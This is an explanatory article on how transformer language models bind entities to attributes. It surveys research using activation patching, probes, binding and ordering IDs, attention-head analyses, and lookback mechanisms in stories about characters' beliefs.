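# Variable binding in transformers and its role in reasoning about hypotheticals

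## What binding is and how it is studied inside a transformer

Variable binding, or binding for short, is the representation of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. An entity is a person or thing, such as Ann or a numbered box, and an attribute is something the text links to it, such as a taste, a place or the contents of a box. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in human perception, where a viewer must match each colour and shape to the right object. Large language models need binding whenever a text mentions more than one person or object. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), which investigates how these models represent several entities at once, a model without some form of binding could probably not hold a basic conversation.

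The answer to "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" is Ann. Swapping the two foods changes the answer to Pete, although each word still appears the same number of times. A system that registered only which words occur would be in the same state after either text, so it could do no better than guess. It also needs to register which person is paired with which food. A simple distance rule, such as choosing the last name before "pie", isn't enough, because in "Ann, unlike Pete, loves pie" that name is Pete.

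Binding differs from recalling facts learned in training. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses an example that needs both. The text says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The model stores the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. Only this text links Bob to Thailand, so that link must be in the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes for each input. Either ability can fail without the other. A model that answers Paris has made a binding error, while one that answers Chiang Mai has linked Bob to the right country but recalled the wrong capital.

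### The older dispute about networks and structure

Researchers disputed whether neural networks could represent pairings long before transformers existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks of the day lacked the structured representations that thought requires. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on six features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The same six features also fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate the two, but the network would then need roughly as many features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from what they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", as one would expect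 if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They conceded that a network could implement a symbol-processing machine, but held that the symbol processing would then be what explained thought.

Smolensky began the work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a response to this attack. His method binds two vectors (lists of numbers) by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and then adds up the results for all the pairs. If Ann is (1, 0) and Pete is (0, 1), and pie is (1, 0) and jam is (0, 1), then adding the four vectors gives (2, 2) whoever loves what. But the product of pie and Ann is a two-by-two grid with a 1 in the pie row and the Ann column and zeros elsewhere. Adding the grid for jam and Pete gives a different sum from the one for the exchanged text, and multiplying that sum by Ann's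 vector returns the vector for pie. So a network can, in principle, store pairings using only numbers. Whether this met the philosophical challenge remained contested. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several that their designers or others had proposed as answers, and says it is generally unclear whether they succeed.

Showing that a construction would work does not show that trained models use it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted Smolensky's formula to the internal states of current models as they processed sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. The formula accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in each language model they analysed. This is a substantial fit, but it leaves room for a good deal of other structure. The result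 is also more about how a model stores a sentence than about the steps it takes to answer a question about it, which depend on the transformer's design.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in one Llama model, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note.) It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector at a position outright. Each one adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

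new state = old state + output of attention + output of the multilayer perceptron

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer, works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so any link between "Ann" and "pie" depends on it.

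Attention works by matching. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from the state at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at each available position *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. The larger this score, the better the match. After scaling, a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

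weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over the available positions. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the result into the residual stream at *i*. In the example, a query formed at the question might match the key at the earlier "pie", and the value from that position would carry information from the state there, perhaps including Ann's name. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets this in Smolensky's terms, with keys as roles, values as their fillers, and attention as an approximate way of retrieving a filler. The paper is a conceptual proposal, not an experiment, but it suggests how errors could arise. If two keys are similar, the weight spreads over both positions and the head retrieves a mixture of their values.

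A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In "Ann loves pie", therefore, the state at "Ann" cannot contain anything about pie, and the model can only pair the two at "pie" or later. It could copy Ann's name into the state at "pie", or it could attach a matching internal label, called a binding ID, to both words and use the labels to pair them later. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

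### Activation patching

To find out which states matter, researchers replace part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run, and observe what happens to the answer. This is activation patching. On the example it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the target text, "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", and check that it answers "Ann".
2. Run it on a second text, "Pete loves pie. Ann loves jam. Who loves pie?", check that it answers "Pete", and save the activations. This is the source run.
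3. Run the target text again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the residual stream with the saved vector from the source run.
4. Let the remaining layers do their work, and compare the probabilities of "Ann" and "Pete".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Before the first layer, the vector at the final question mark is the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and the answer stays "Ann". After the last layer, the vector at that position alone determines the next token, so the patch must change the answer to "Pete". The answer flips at some layer in between, and by that layer information about the pairing has reached the end of the text. The two texts contain the same words, so a difference in vocabulary cannot cause the flip.

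Researchers who patch a state in the middle of the text must also decide whether to let later states change, because a changed state at "pie" would normally alter everything computed after it. Feng and Steinhardt hold the later states of the context fixed, which separates what each position stores from what it passes on.

Patching gives limited causal evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch reveals only what differs between the two chosen texts, and that its results do not extend to texts of another kind. Moving a state from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while moving a state the other way tests whether the answer depends on it. These tests can disagree. If two components carry the same information, disrupting either one alone may change nothing,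 and a researcher could wrongly dismiss both. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, traced the difficulty to interactions between components, since the measured effect of one depends partly on the state of others. They found that patching missed or exaggerated the importance of some components for this reason in a well-studied mechanism of the older model GPT-2. A patch that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes the answer as predicted.

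The more ambitious experiments test predictions of this kind. Suppose a researcher conjectures that, at some middle layer, the question mark's state does not yet contain the name "Ann" but only something like "the second person mentioned". For the source run, the researcher picks "Ann loves pie. Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?" Without patching, the model answers "Ann" to both texts. But Ann comes first in the source text, so the conjecture implies that the patched state means "the first person mentioned", which in the target text is Pete. If the state already held the name, the patched run would still answer "Ann". The conjecture thus predicts an answer that neither run gives without patching, which makes it easy to refute.

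Many papers call a patch used in this way an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of text pairs for which the patched model answers as the hypothesis predicts. Guessing between two names already yields an accuracy of 0.5, and a rival hypothesis that predicts the same answers earns the same score. Barez and colleagues also warn that a very flexible mathematical mapping between a hypothesis and a network can make even a randomly initialised network appear to follow the proposed procedure.

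### Probes and what they leave open

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict information from a model's internal state. To build one for the example, they would record the state at the question mark in thousands of texts about people and foods, label each state with the correct person, and fit a formula, usually a weighted sum of the state's numbers, that predicts the label. If the probe does well on new texts, the state contains enough information to work out the answer.

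A probe may recover the pairing of a variable with its value from a model's hidden state even if later layers never use that information. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with the right answer. A powerful probe could compute the pairing itself from a state that records the words and their order, even if the model had not computed it. Researchers check for this last possibility with control tasks, in which they attach random labels to the inputs and train the same probe again. Only the margin by which the probe does better on the real task than on the random one is evidence that the model computed the pairing.

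A model's states can contain information that has little effect on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple linear method could recover the broader category above a concept from a model's states, and whether changing the states along the directions it found would change the model's word predictions. Both worked fairly well in two Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often recoverable, but changing the states along those directions had only a weak effect on the output. The same can happen with bindings. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe often recovered the correct value on trials the model had answered wrongly.

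To test whether the model uses what a probe found, researchers remove the component of the state that lies along the probe's direction and measure whether the model gets worse. If it does, that component probably mattered, provided the deletion did not damage other information. If it does not, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and patching or a similar intervention to test them.

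### Hypotheticals, counterfactuals and confabulation

The example so far involves only what the text states as fact. A hypothetical is a situation that someone supposes for the sake of reasoning, whether or not it is real. It is a counterfactual when it conflicts with what is known from the text or from stored knowledge. "Suppose Ann loved jam" is counterfactual after a text stating that she loves pie, and "suppose the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome" is counterfactual for anyone who knows it stands in Paris. Counterfactual reasoning is working out what would follow from such a supposition.

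Confabulation is a fluent, confident statement that is false or that nothing in the model's input supports, whatever its cause. If a model summarises the example as "Ann loves jam", it has confabulated by attaching Pete's attribute to Ann. Adding that Ann is forty years old would also be confabulation, but mixing up the people and foods in the text could not have produced that claim.

The example can be extended to include a hypothetical: "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. Suppose Ann loved jam; what should we buy?" To answer correctly, the model first has to bind the supposed value, jam, to Ann. Second, it has to keep that pairing separate from the actual one, in which she loves pie, and from stored knowledge, which matters more in cases like the Eiffel Tower. Third, it has to infer that there is no reason to buy pie, since both people now love jam. Only the first two steps are binding, and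 a model could fail at the third, inference, even if every pairing were correct.

The answer often does not reveal which job went wrong. A model that proposes buying jam and pie may have used Ann's actual taste instead of the supposed one, which is a binding error. Or it may have paired Ann with jam but failed to take pie off the shopping list. Asking the model what Ann loves in the supposed case, or patching the internal state that carries her taste, can help distinguish the two errors.

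## Binding IDs and ordering IDs in short texts

To patch the state that carries Ann's taste, a researcher has to know where the model keeps that information and what marks it as hers. Feng and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that models mostly rely on binding IDs, which are matching labels on a person and the food that goes with them. When asked about Ann, the model finds the food whose label matches hers, so it need not have copied her name into the state at that food.

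### Replacing and moving the stored states

Most of their experiments use short texts like the one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. Every name and country is a single token. The main model is LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model with roughly 30 billion weights.

In their first test, a source text might put Carol in the capital of Japan. Feng and Steinhardt copy the states at "Japan", from all layers, over those at "France" in the original text, leave the other states alone, and then ask about Alice. The model gave a high probability to the new capital (Tokyo, in this example) when asked about the first person, and it still answered correctly about the second. If the state at "Japan" contained Carol's name, the search for Alice's country should have failed. When they replaced the states for the name as well,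 the model linked Carol to Tokyo, and a question about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all the candidates. So the state at the country carries something that links it to whoever is named first, whether that is Alice or Carol. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability.

Feng and Steinhardt's second test checks whether that something is simply the country's position in the text. In the models they studied, an attention head rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before comparing them. No layer adds a position vector to the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt could therefore leave the stored states unchanged and change only the angle, so that later tokens would treat a name as if it were somewhere else in the text. They moved the two names one token at a time until the names had swapped positions, then did the same with the two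 countries.

If the model paired names with countries by position, this exchange should have reversed its answers, but moving the names changed almost nothing. As a country moved later, it gradually became a slightly more likely answer, and the effect was the same for both questions. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias towards recent tokens and correct for it in their accuracy measure by subtracting the median score of the candidate in each slot. They call this finding position independence.

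### Swapping the ID vectors

Both tests leave open what an ID looks like inside the model. The simplest possibility is that it is a vector and that the model adds it to the vector for the word:

state at a country = vector for the country + attribute ID vector

state at a name = vector for the name + entity ID vector

The two ID vectors of a pair can differ, as long as the model can match one with the other.

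Nobody can read an ID vector off directly, because it always comes mixed with a word. But the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first. Since any country could appear in either place, the vectors for the countries cancel out. What remains is a vector *d*, the second attribute ID minus the first. Adding it to one country and subtracting it from the other should exchange their labels:

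France + first ID + *d* = France + second ID

Thailand + second ID − *d* = Thailand + first ID

Alice still has the first entity ID, so the model should now place her in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping only the names' IDs should have the same effect. Swapping both pairs of IDs restores the matches, so the answers should be right again. In the accuracies below, an answer is correct if it agrees with the original text.

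| Change to the states | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model almost always gave the other person's city, which means that it still had a pairing, but the reverse of the one in the text. If it had lost the pairing, it would have been right about half the time by guessing between the two cities. The random vectors had the same length as the real ones, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the reversal. The recovery when both sides change places is also hard to explain unless the model compares the two labels.

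Feng and Steinhardt next asked which vectors can serve as IDs. Using the smaller LLaMA 13b, they removed the difference between the IDs of two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new vectors built from combinations of known ID differences. When the two new IDs were close together, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. When they were far apart, the model could tell the pairs apart again, even if it had not produced that combination itself. IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous region of the model's state space, in which distance determines how easily the model confuses two pairs. Binding errors could arise in one way when a text leaves two people with IDs that are too close together. However, the experiment created such IDs artificially and does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

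### Why addition is enough

Addition may look too weak for this job. If a model described a red square and a blue circle with a single vector, by adding up the parts, it would lose the pairing, just as the sum of Ann, Pete, pie and jam did:

red + square + blue + circle = red + circle + blue + square

If a scene is represented by adding the vectors for its parts, a duck perched on a capybara has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck, an example from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024). Adding the vectors for a red square and a blue triangle produces what *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) calls "ghost" memories of objects that were never there, such as a red triangle.

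Adding ID vectors to the single sum would not help. The total for the red square and blue circle would be

red + ID 1 + square + ID 1 + blue + ID 2 + circle + ID 2

and the total for the red circle and blue square contains exactly the same terms in another order. The labels are all present, but nothing in the total says which word each one came with.

A transformer avoids the problem because it never has to form this total. "Red", "square", "blue" and "circle" each have their own token position and residual stream, so the model holds four separate vectors, each the sum of one word and one label. Attention scores each position separately, so a query that carries the first ID can match the key at "square" and retrieve the value there without interference from the label at "circle", unless the two labels are similar. Smolensky needed multiplication because he wanted to store a whole structure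 in one vector, but addition is enough when every item has its own vector. A token that belongs to two pairings at once is harder to handle, since its state has to hold two labels.

An ID of this kind has no content of its own, like a database key that links two records without describing either. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that methods that search a model's states for directions with a recognisable meaning could therefore miss binding, since two IDs only need to differ. One way round this is to compare the IDs at two tokens without interpreting either. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, set out to read whole statements from a model's states in this way, for example that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist.

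### Other tasks, larger models and an exception

If IDs are general-purpose labels, those from one kind of text should work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took texts from the capitals task with three people and replaced the differences between the IDs with ones they had measured on other tasks. The capitals task's own IDs gave an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for chance.

- Labels from a parallel list ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively") gave 0.87.
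- Labels from texts about people and the fruits they like gave 0.80.
- Labels from texts about coloured shapes gave 0.71.
- Labels from short biographies, in which the model must infer each person's occupation, gave 0.47.
- Random vectors gave 0.31, and adding nothing gave 0.30.

The parallel list is the most informative of these because it names all the people before any of the countries, so its labels cannot simply mark words that share a sentence. The result for biographies may be weak because each biography spans many tokens, while the method assumes that an attribute is located at a single token.

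Feng and Steinhardt rotated the labels of three pairs in Pythia and LLaMA models, giving the first pair's label to the second and so on. The answers rotated with the labels more often in larger models, and the mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of both families.

A further experiment is closer to reasoning. The text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, along with similar statements about three other cities. To name Elizabeth's favourite colour, the model has to retrieve her country, recall its capital and look up the colour. LLaMA 65b answered correctly 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Exchanging the IDs on one side lowered this to between 24 and 28 per cent, and exchanging them on both sides brought it back to between 71 and 77. Accuracy did not fall as low as in the simple task, where it dropped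 almost to zero, but the result shows that a change to the pairing still affects the answer after two later steps. A wrong pairing can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion even if every later step is sound.

Models also use methods other than binding IDs. In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt describe a multiple-choice task in which the model first reads the options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then reads a film review and answers with a letter. LLaMA 30b could not do the task in this order, so they used Tulu 13b, a model further trained on instructions. Their source text had the same options with the letters swapped.

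If the model used binding IDs, the state at "Negative" would contain only the option and the label for the first line. Both are the same in the two texts, so copying that state across should change nothing. But when Feng and Steinhardt copied just the states at the end of each option word and at the white space after it, the answers switched almost completely, so the state at the option must already have contained the letter. They call this direct binding, the alternative that the capitals experiments had ruled out. It remains unclear why a model uses one method or the other. The two cases differ in task, model and training.

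### A label for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order is a large part of what the labels contain, so calling them "first" and "second", as above, describes their content as well as telling them apart. Their texts listed seven pairs, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the state at "Z" in that last phrase, and repeated this for the other boxes and for 1,000 texts.

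Dai and colleagues looked for structure in the states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Although the method is given no information about order, the states at layer 8 of Llama2-7B lay along a line in the order in which the boxes first appeared, regardless of their letters. They call the information along this line an ordering ID. In the earliest and latest layers, the states were not clearly separated by order.

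They then moved the state for the first box along the line in equal steps. In one text, the seven items were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the correct answer was coffee.

| Steps along the line | Item expected | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

A plausible explanation for the repeated "map" is that each place in the order covers a stretch of the line, not a single point. Two steps can therefore land in the same stretch, or one step can skip over a neighbouring one.

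The pattern also held on average. As the steps increased, each item's score rose and then fell, peaking at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. After three steps, for example, the fourth item was the most common answer. In Llama2-7B, the fifth item's score had risen by about 5 at its peak. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities, so a rise of 5 multiplies an item's odds against an item whose score is unchanged by about 150. Dai and colleagues found similar results with five other kinds of sentence, including ones about people selling or moving things, and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The peak was about twice as high in Float-7B, which they describe as a model fine-tuned on code, and they suggest that this fine-tuning may strengthen the use of order. But they also scaled the intervention up more in that model, so the comparison is rough.

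The line could still have reflected token position rather than order, since later boxes also have higher token positions. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every token but preserves the order. The states' places on the line correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length. In another version, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that an interjection occupied the second box's original position. Moving one step along the line still led the model to the second item.

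The states still carried the order, almost as clearly as before, in texts that mention the same items and boxes without putting anything in a box, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". A model apparently numbers the things in a list whether or not they are related, so it cannot infer from the number alone that the apple is in Box E. The binding depends on the model treating two equal numbers as a match.

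### Order without position

Ordering IDs seem at first to conflict with position independence. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of two names, the model's answers stayed the same, but when Dai and colleagues changed a marker of order, the answers changed accordingly.

The conflict disappears because Feng and Steinhardt intervene only after the model has read the text. While reading, the model writes something like "first" or "second" into the states at the names and countries, presumably using their positions. Feng and Steinhardt keep these finished states, change the angle that represents position, and let the model process the question. The new angle makes Alice's name seem to come later in the text, but the states at her name and at "France" both still contain "first", so the model matches them as before.

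Position independence therefore rules out only one use of position, in which the model matches names with countries by their positions when the question is asked. It does not show where the labels came from. The vector *d* cannot show this either, because it is the average difference between the second item and the first, and so would include any marker of order. An ordering ID would also help to explain why labels transfer between tasks, since the second shape in a list is second in the same sense as the second country.

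The claim that binding IDs and ordering IDs are the same is still an inference. Feng and Steinhardt changed states in the text, while Dai and colleagues changed the state at the box's name in the question. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly observe how the two kinds of label interact, or how the number gets from the list to the question. Research on stories about beliefs has since traced this sort of retrieval as a series of lookbacks, in which a later token holds a pointer that matches an address at an earlier token.

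### Attention to the right place

Feng and Steinhardt guessed that certain attention heads compare binding IDs, because the comparison is similar to how a head scores a query against a key. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found evidence for this in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They gave the models lists of nine objects in nine boxes and selected the heads that most often attended to the correct box. They then isolated the part of the match between query and key that depends on order in these heads. This part usually took up only two or three dimensions.

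They then swapped this part between the key of the correct box and that of another box, and some of the attention moved to the other box. When they also swapped a second part, which carries the identity of the object in question, most of the attention moved. Swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. So heads compare order labels, but they combine them with other information. However, the experiment measured where the heads attended, and attending to the right box does not necessarily produce the right answer.

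Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows that a head's attention can fit a task even when the head does not supply the answer. Xu had three models complete texts such as "Ann lives in Rome. Pete lives in Paris. Ann lives in". The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion weights per token. In each model, Xu picked the five heads whose attention from the last word best picked out the correct city. Xu then removed their contribution by replacing each head's output with its average over many texts. If these heads supplied the answer, accuracy should have dropped.

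When Xu removed five heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from 49 to 86.4 per cent. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Removing any one of the five alone also improved accuracy. The five heads had attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token, which is common in heads and has little to do with the task. Their output seems to have obscured a pairing that the rest of the model had already computed. If so, a model can fail a binding question even when it has the correct binding.

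In the other two models, by contrast, the most important heads that Xu tested were ones that attend to the previous token, regardless of position in the text. Removing them lowered the score by 32 points in OLMo and 37.6 in OLMoE, while removing the five heads that attended to the correct city lowered it by 26.6 and 9.2. Attention to the correct city was therefore a fair guide to the importance of those five heads in OLMo, but a poor one in OLMoE, where removing random heads caused a drop of about 6 points.

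Xu notes that Pythia, the model that was worst at the task to begin with, is the only clear case of heads that work against the answer. This case does not show that such heads are common, but it does show that without an intervention, a picture of attention running from a question to the right word cannot establish how a model found its answer.

### Short lists and fixed templates

The main experiments on binding IDs use two or three pairs, and those on ordering IDs use seven. Both use fixed sentence templates in which the first entity goes with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on. Because order fully determines the pairing in these texts, a model can do very well by matching each entity to the attribute in the same position. Order is less reliable in a sentence like "Ann, unlike Pete, loves pie", which names two people and one food. Order alone also stops being enough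 as regular lists get longer, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models then combine it with other ways of retrieving an item.

A later paper from the group behind the ordering-ID study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), goes somewhat beyond these templates. It uses texts of several sentences in which each person or thing has several attributes. For example, one person was born in one city and now lives in another, so a single number per person could not distinguish the two cities. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the states at the attributes formed a grid, with the order of the entities along one axis and the order of the relations (born in, lives in) along the other. Shifting a state along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing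 the states within the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

The grid also remained when the researchers shuffled the attributes of the later entities. If "lives in" came second for the first person, it kept the second place on the relation axis even where a later sentence mentioned it first, so the number is not merely a running count of words. The axis also reflects meaning to some extent, since relations with similar meanings had similar places on it.

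These texts are still synthetic, although a language model rewrote some of them to sound more natural. The two models have only about 8 billion weights each, and the largest model that Feng and Steinhardt used, LLaMA 65b, dates from 2023. The experiments also don't show what determines which of the many things in an ordinary paragraph get a number, or what happens to a thing's number when its role changes, as when a city that was one person's home becomes the subject of the next sentence.

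## How models retrieve answers in stories about beliefs

An ordering ID can mark the apple as the first item in a list, but the model still has to get from that number to the word "apple". Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B does this. Their texts placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F, and ended with "Box F contains the". The model relied on a circuit, or set of connected components, of 72 attention heads. Some heads appear to gather information at the first mention of Box F. Others, at the second mention, work out the right object's place in the list, and a further group passes that place on to the last word of the text. Up to this point, the circuit mainly carries the object's place and not the object itself. The remaining heads then use the place to attend to "apple" and copy the word. When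 the researchers replaced the output of all the other heads in the model with an average, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. The same 72 heads also recovered between 88 and 97 per cent of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar kind of retrieval in stories about what people believe. The paper describes this retrieval in general terms and calls it a lookback.

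In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID, to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs the payload. An attention head forms its query from the pointer at the later token and its key from the address at the earlier token. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one. The pointer and address do not have to be identical, as long as the query and key made from them give a high attention score.

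This method is useful because a model reads the story before the question, when it has no way to determine which facts it will need. If it stores an address beside each fact, it can delay the search until it reaches the question.

Lookbacks resemble induction heads, a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions New York and later contains the word "New" again. The state at "York" holds a copy of the word before it, "New". An induction head at the second "New" attends to "York" because of that copy and predicts "York" as the next word. This takes only one copy, because the second "New" is itself the word to search for. In a lookback, the model has to copy the reference both to the token being searched for and to the token that does the searching. The searching token can therefore have no connection to the story, like the colon after "Answer".

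### One story, step by step

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of stories called CausalToM because existing tests of theory of mind (ToM, the ability to infer what others believe or want) rarely provide the paired texts that patching needs. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers instruct the model to assume that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and to answer "unknown" otherwise.

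Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, appears to proceed as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the states at the names and containers hold ordering IDs. Bob and the bottle are first of their kind, and Carla and the cup are second. The drinks have ordering IDs too.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the state at "coffee" holds copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. These form an address, and the payload beside them is the ID of the drink, "second drink".
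3. The IDs for Carla and the cup also travel through the question, reaching the final colon by layer 34. There they form a pointer that matches the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. In layers 34 to 52, the colon holds "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" serves as a new pointer. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word. This is the answer lookback.

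The address contains both the character and the container. When the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second container, which matches neither drink, and the right answer is "unknown". In a test of this kind, changing only the character's ID changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. However, the procedure that Prakash and colleagues wrote out has no step for a failed match, so it doesn't explain how the model arrives at "unknown".

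### An answer that is right in neither story

The strongest evidence comes from patching the state at the colon. In the target story above, the answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, but the answer is "tea".

If the state at the colon already holds the answer as a word, copying it from the source run should make the model answer "tea". If it holds only the names in the question, the answer should remain "coffee", because the question in both texts is about Carla and the cup. But if it holds the drink's ordering ID, the copied state means "first drink", so the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the target story. "Beer" is wrong in both stories and doesn't appear in the source story.

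The patched model consistently answered "beer" when the patch came between layers 34 and 52. When the patch came after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The results were the same when the researchers patched only a small part of the state, selected for its effect on the answer.

Another experiment located the addresses. The source story had the same people, containers and drinks as the target story, but its two sentences were in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the state at "beer" in the target run with the state at "beer" from the source run, where beer comes second, and did the same for "coffee". This changed only what the model had attached to the words, not the words themselves. Replacing these states at layers 33 to 38 made the model give Bob's drink when asked about Carla's.

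The team also checked that the model copies the IDs to both the address and the pointer. Swapping the IDs at the names and containers reversed the answer only if the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the swap changed the address and the pointer together, so the two still matched and the answer generally stayed the same. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs behaved the same way when both sides of a pair changed labels.

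A story with two drinks cannot rule out a mechanism simpler than a pointer, because a signal that merely switched the model from one drink to the other would also produce "beer". In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) ran a similar test with lists of four facts about who eats which dish, where a simple switch between two options could not pick out the right dish. Zhou replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt that listed different people and dishes and whose question concerned a different place in the list. If that question was about the third fact, for example, the model should answer with the third dish in its own list if it uses a pointer. Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted dish in 81 per cent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 72 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 51 per cent.

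In later layers, the patched state began to carry the dish from the source list instead, much as the colon changes from holding an ID to holding a word. One answer, "baked apple crumble", combined the first word of the source's dish with the dish in Gemma's own list.

Zhou's experiments also help to establish whether the number refers to people or facts. In the restaurant stories, the second character, the second drink and the second sentence always go together. Zhou separated them with texts like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. After a question about someone in Carol's position, the state was closer to the usual one for the second fact than to the one for the third in 96 to 99 per cent of cases. At this stage the number therefore seems to give the position of the fact rather than the person, which is compatible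 with a pointer to the second drink.

### When one character can see the other

A longer version of the restaurant story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, so "unknown" is no longer the right answer to a question about his belief.

Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback makes this change. While reading the sentence about who can see whom, the model forms a label they call a visibility ID. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer. The payload then brings in information about Carla, which the model uses to update Bob's belief.

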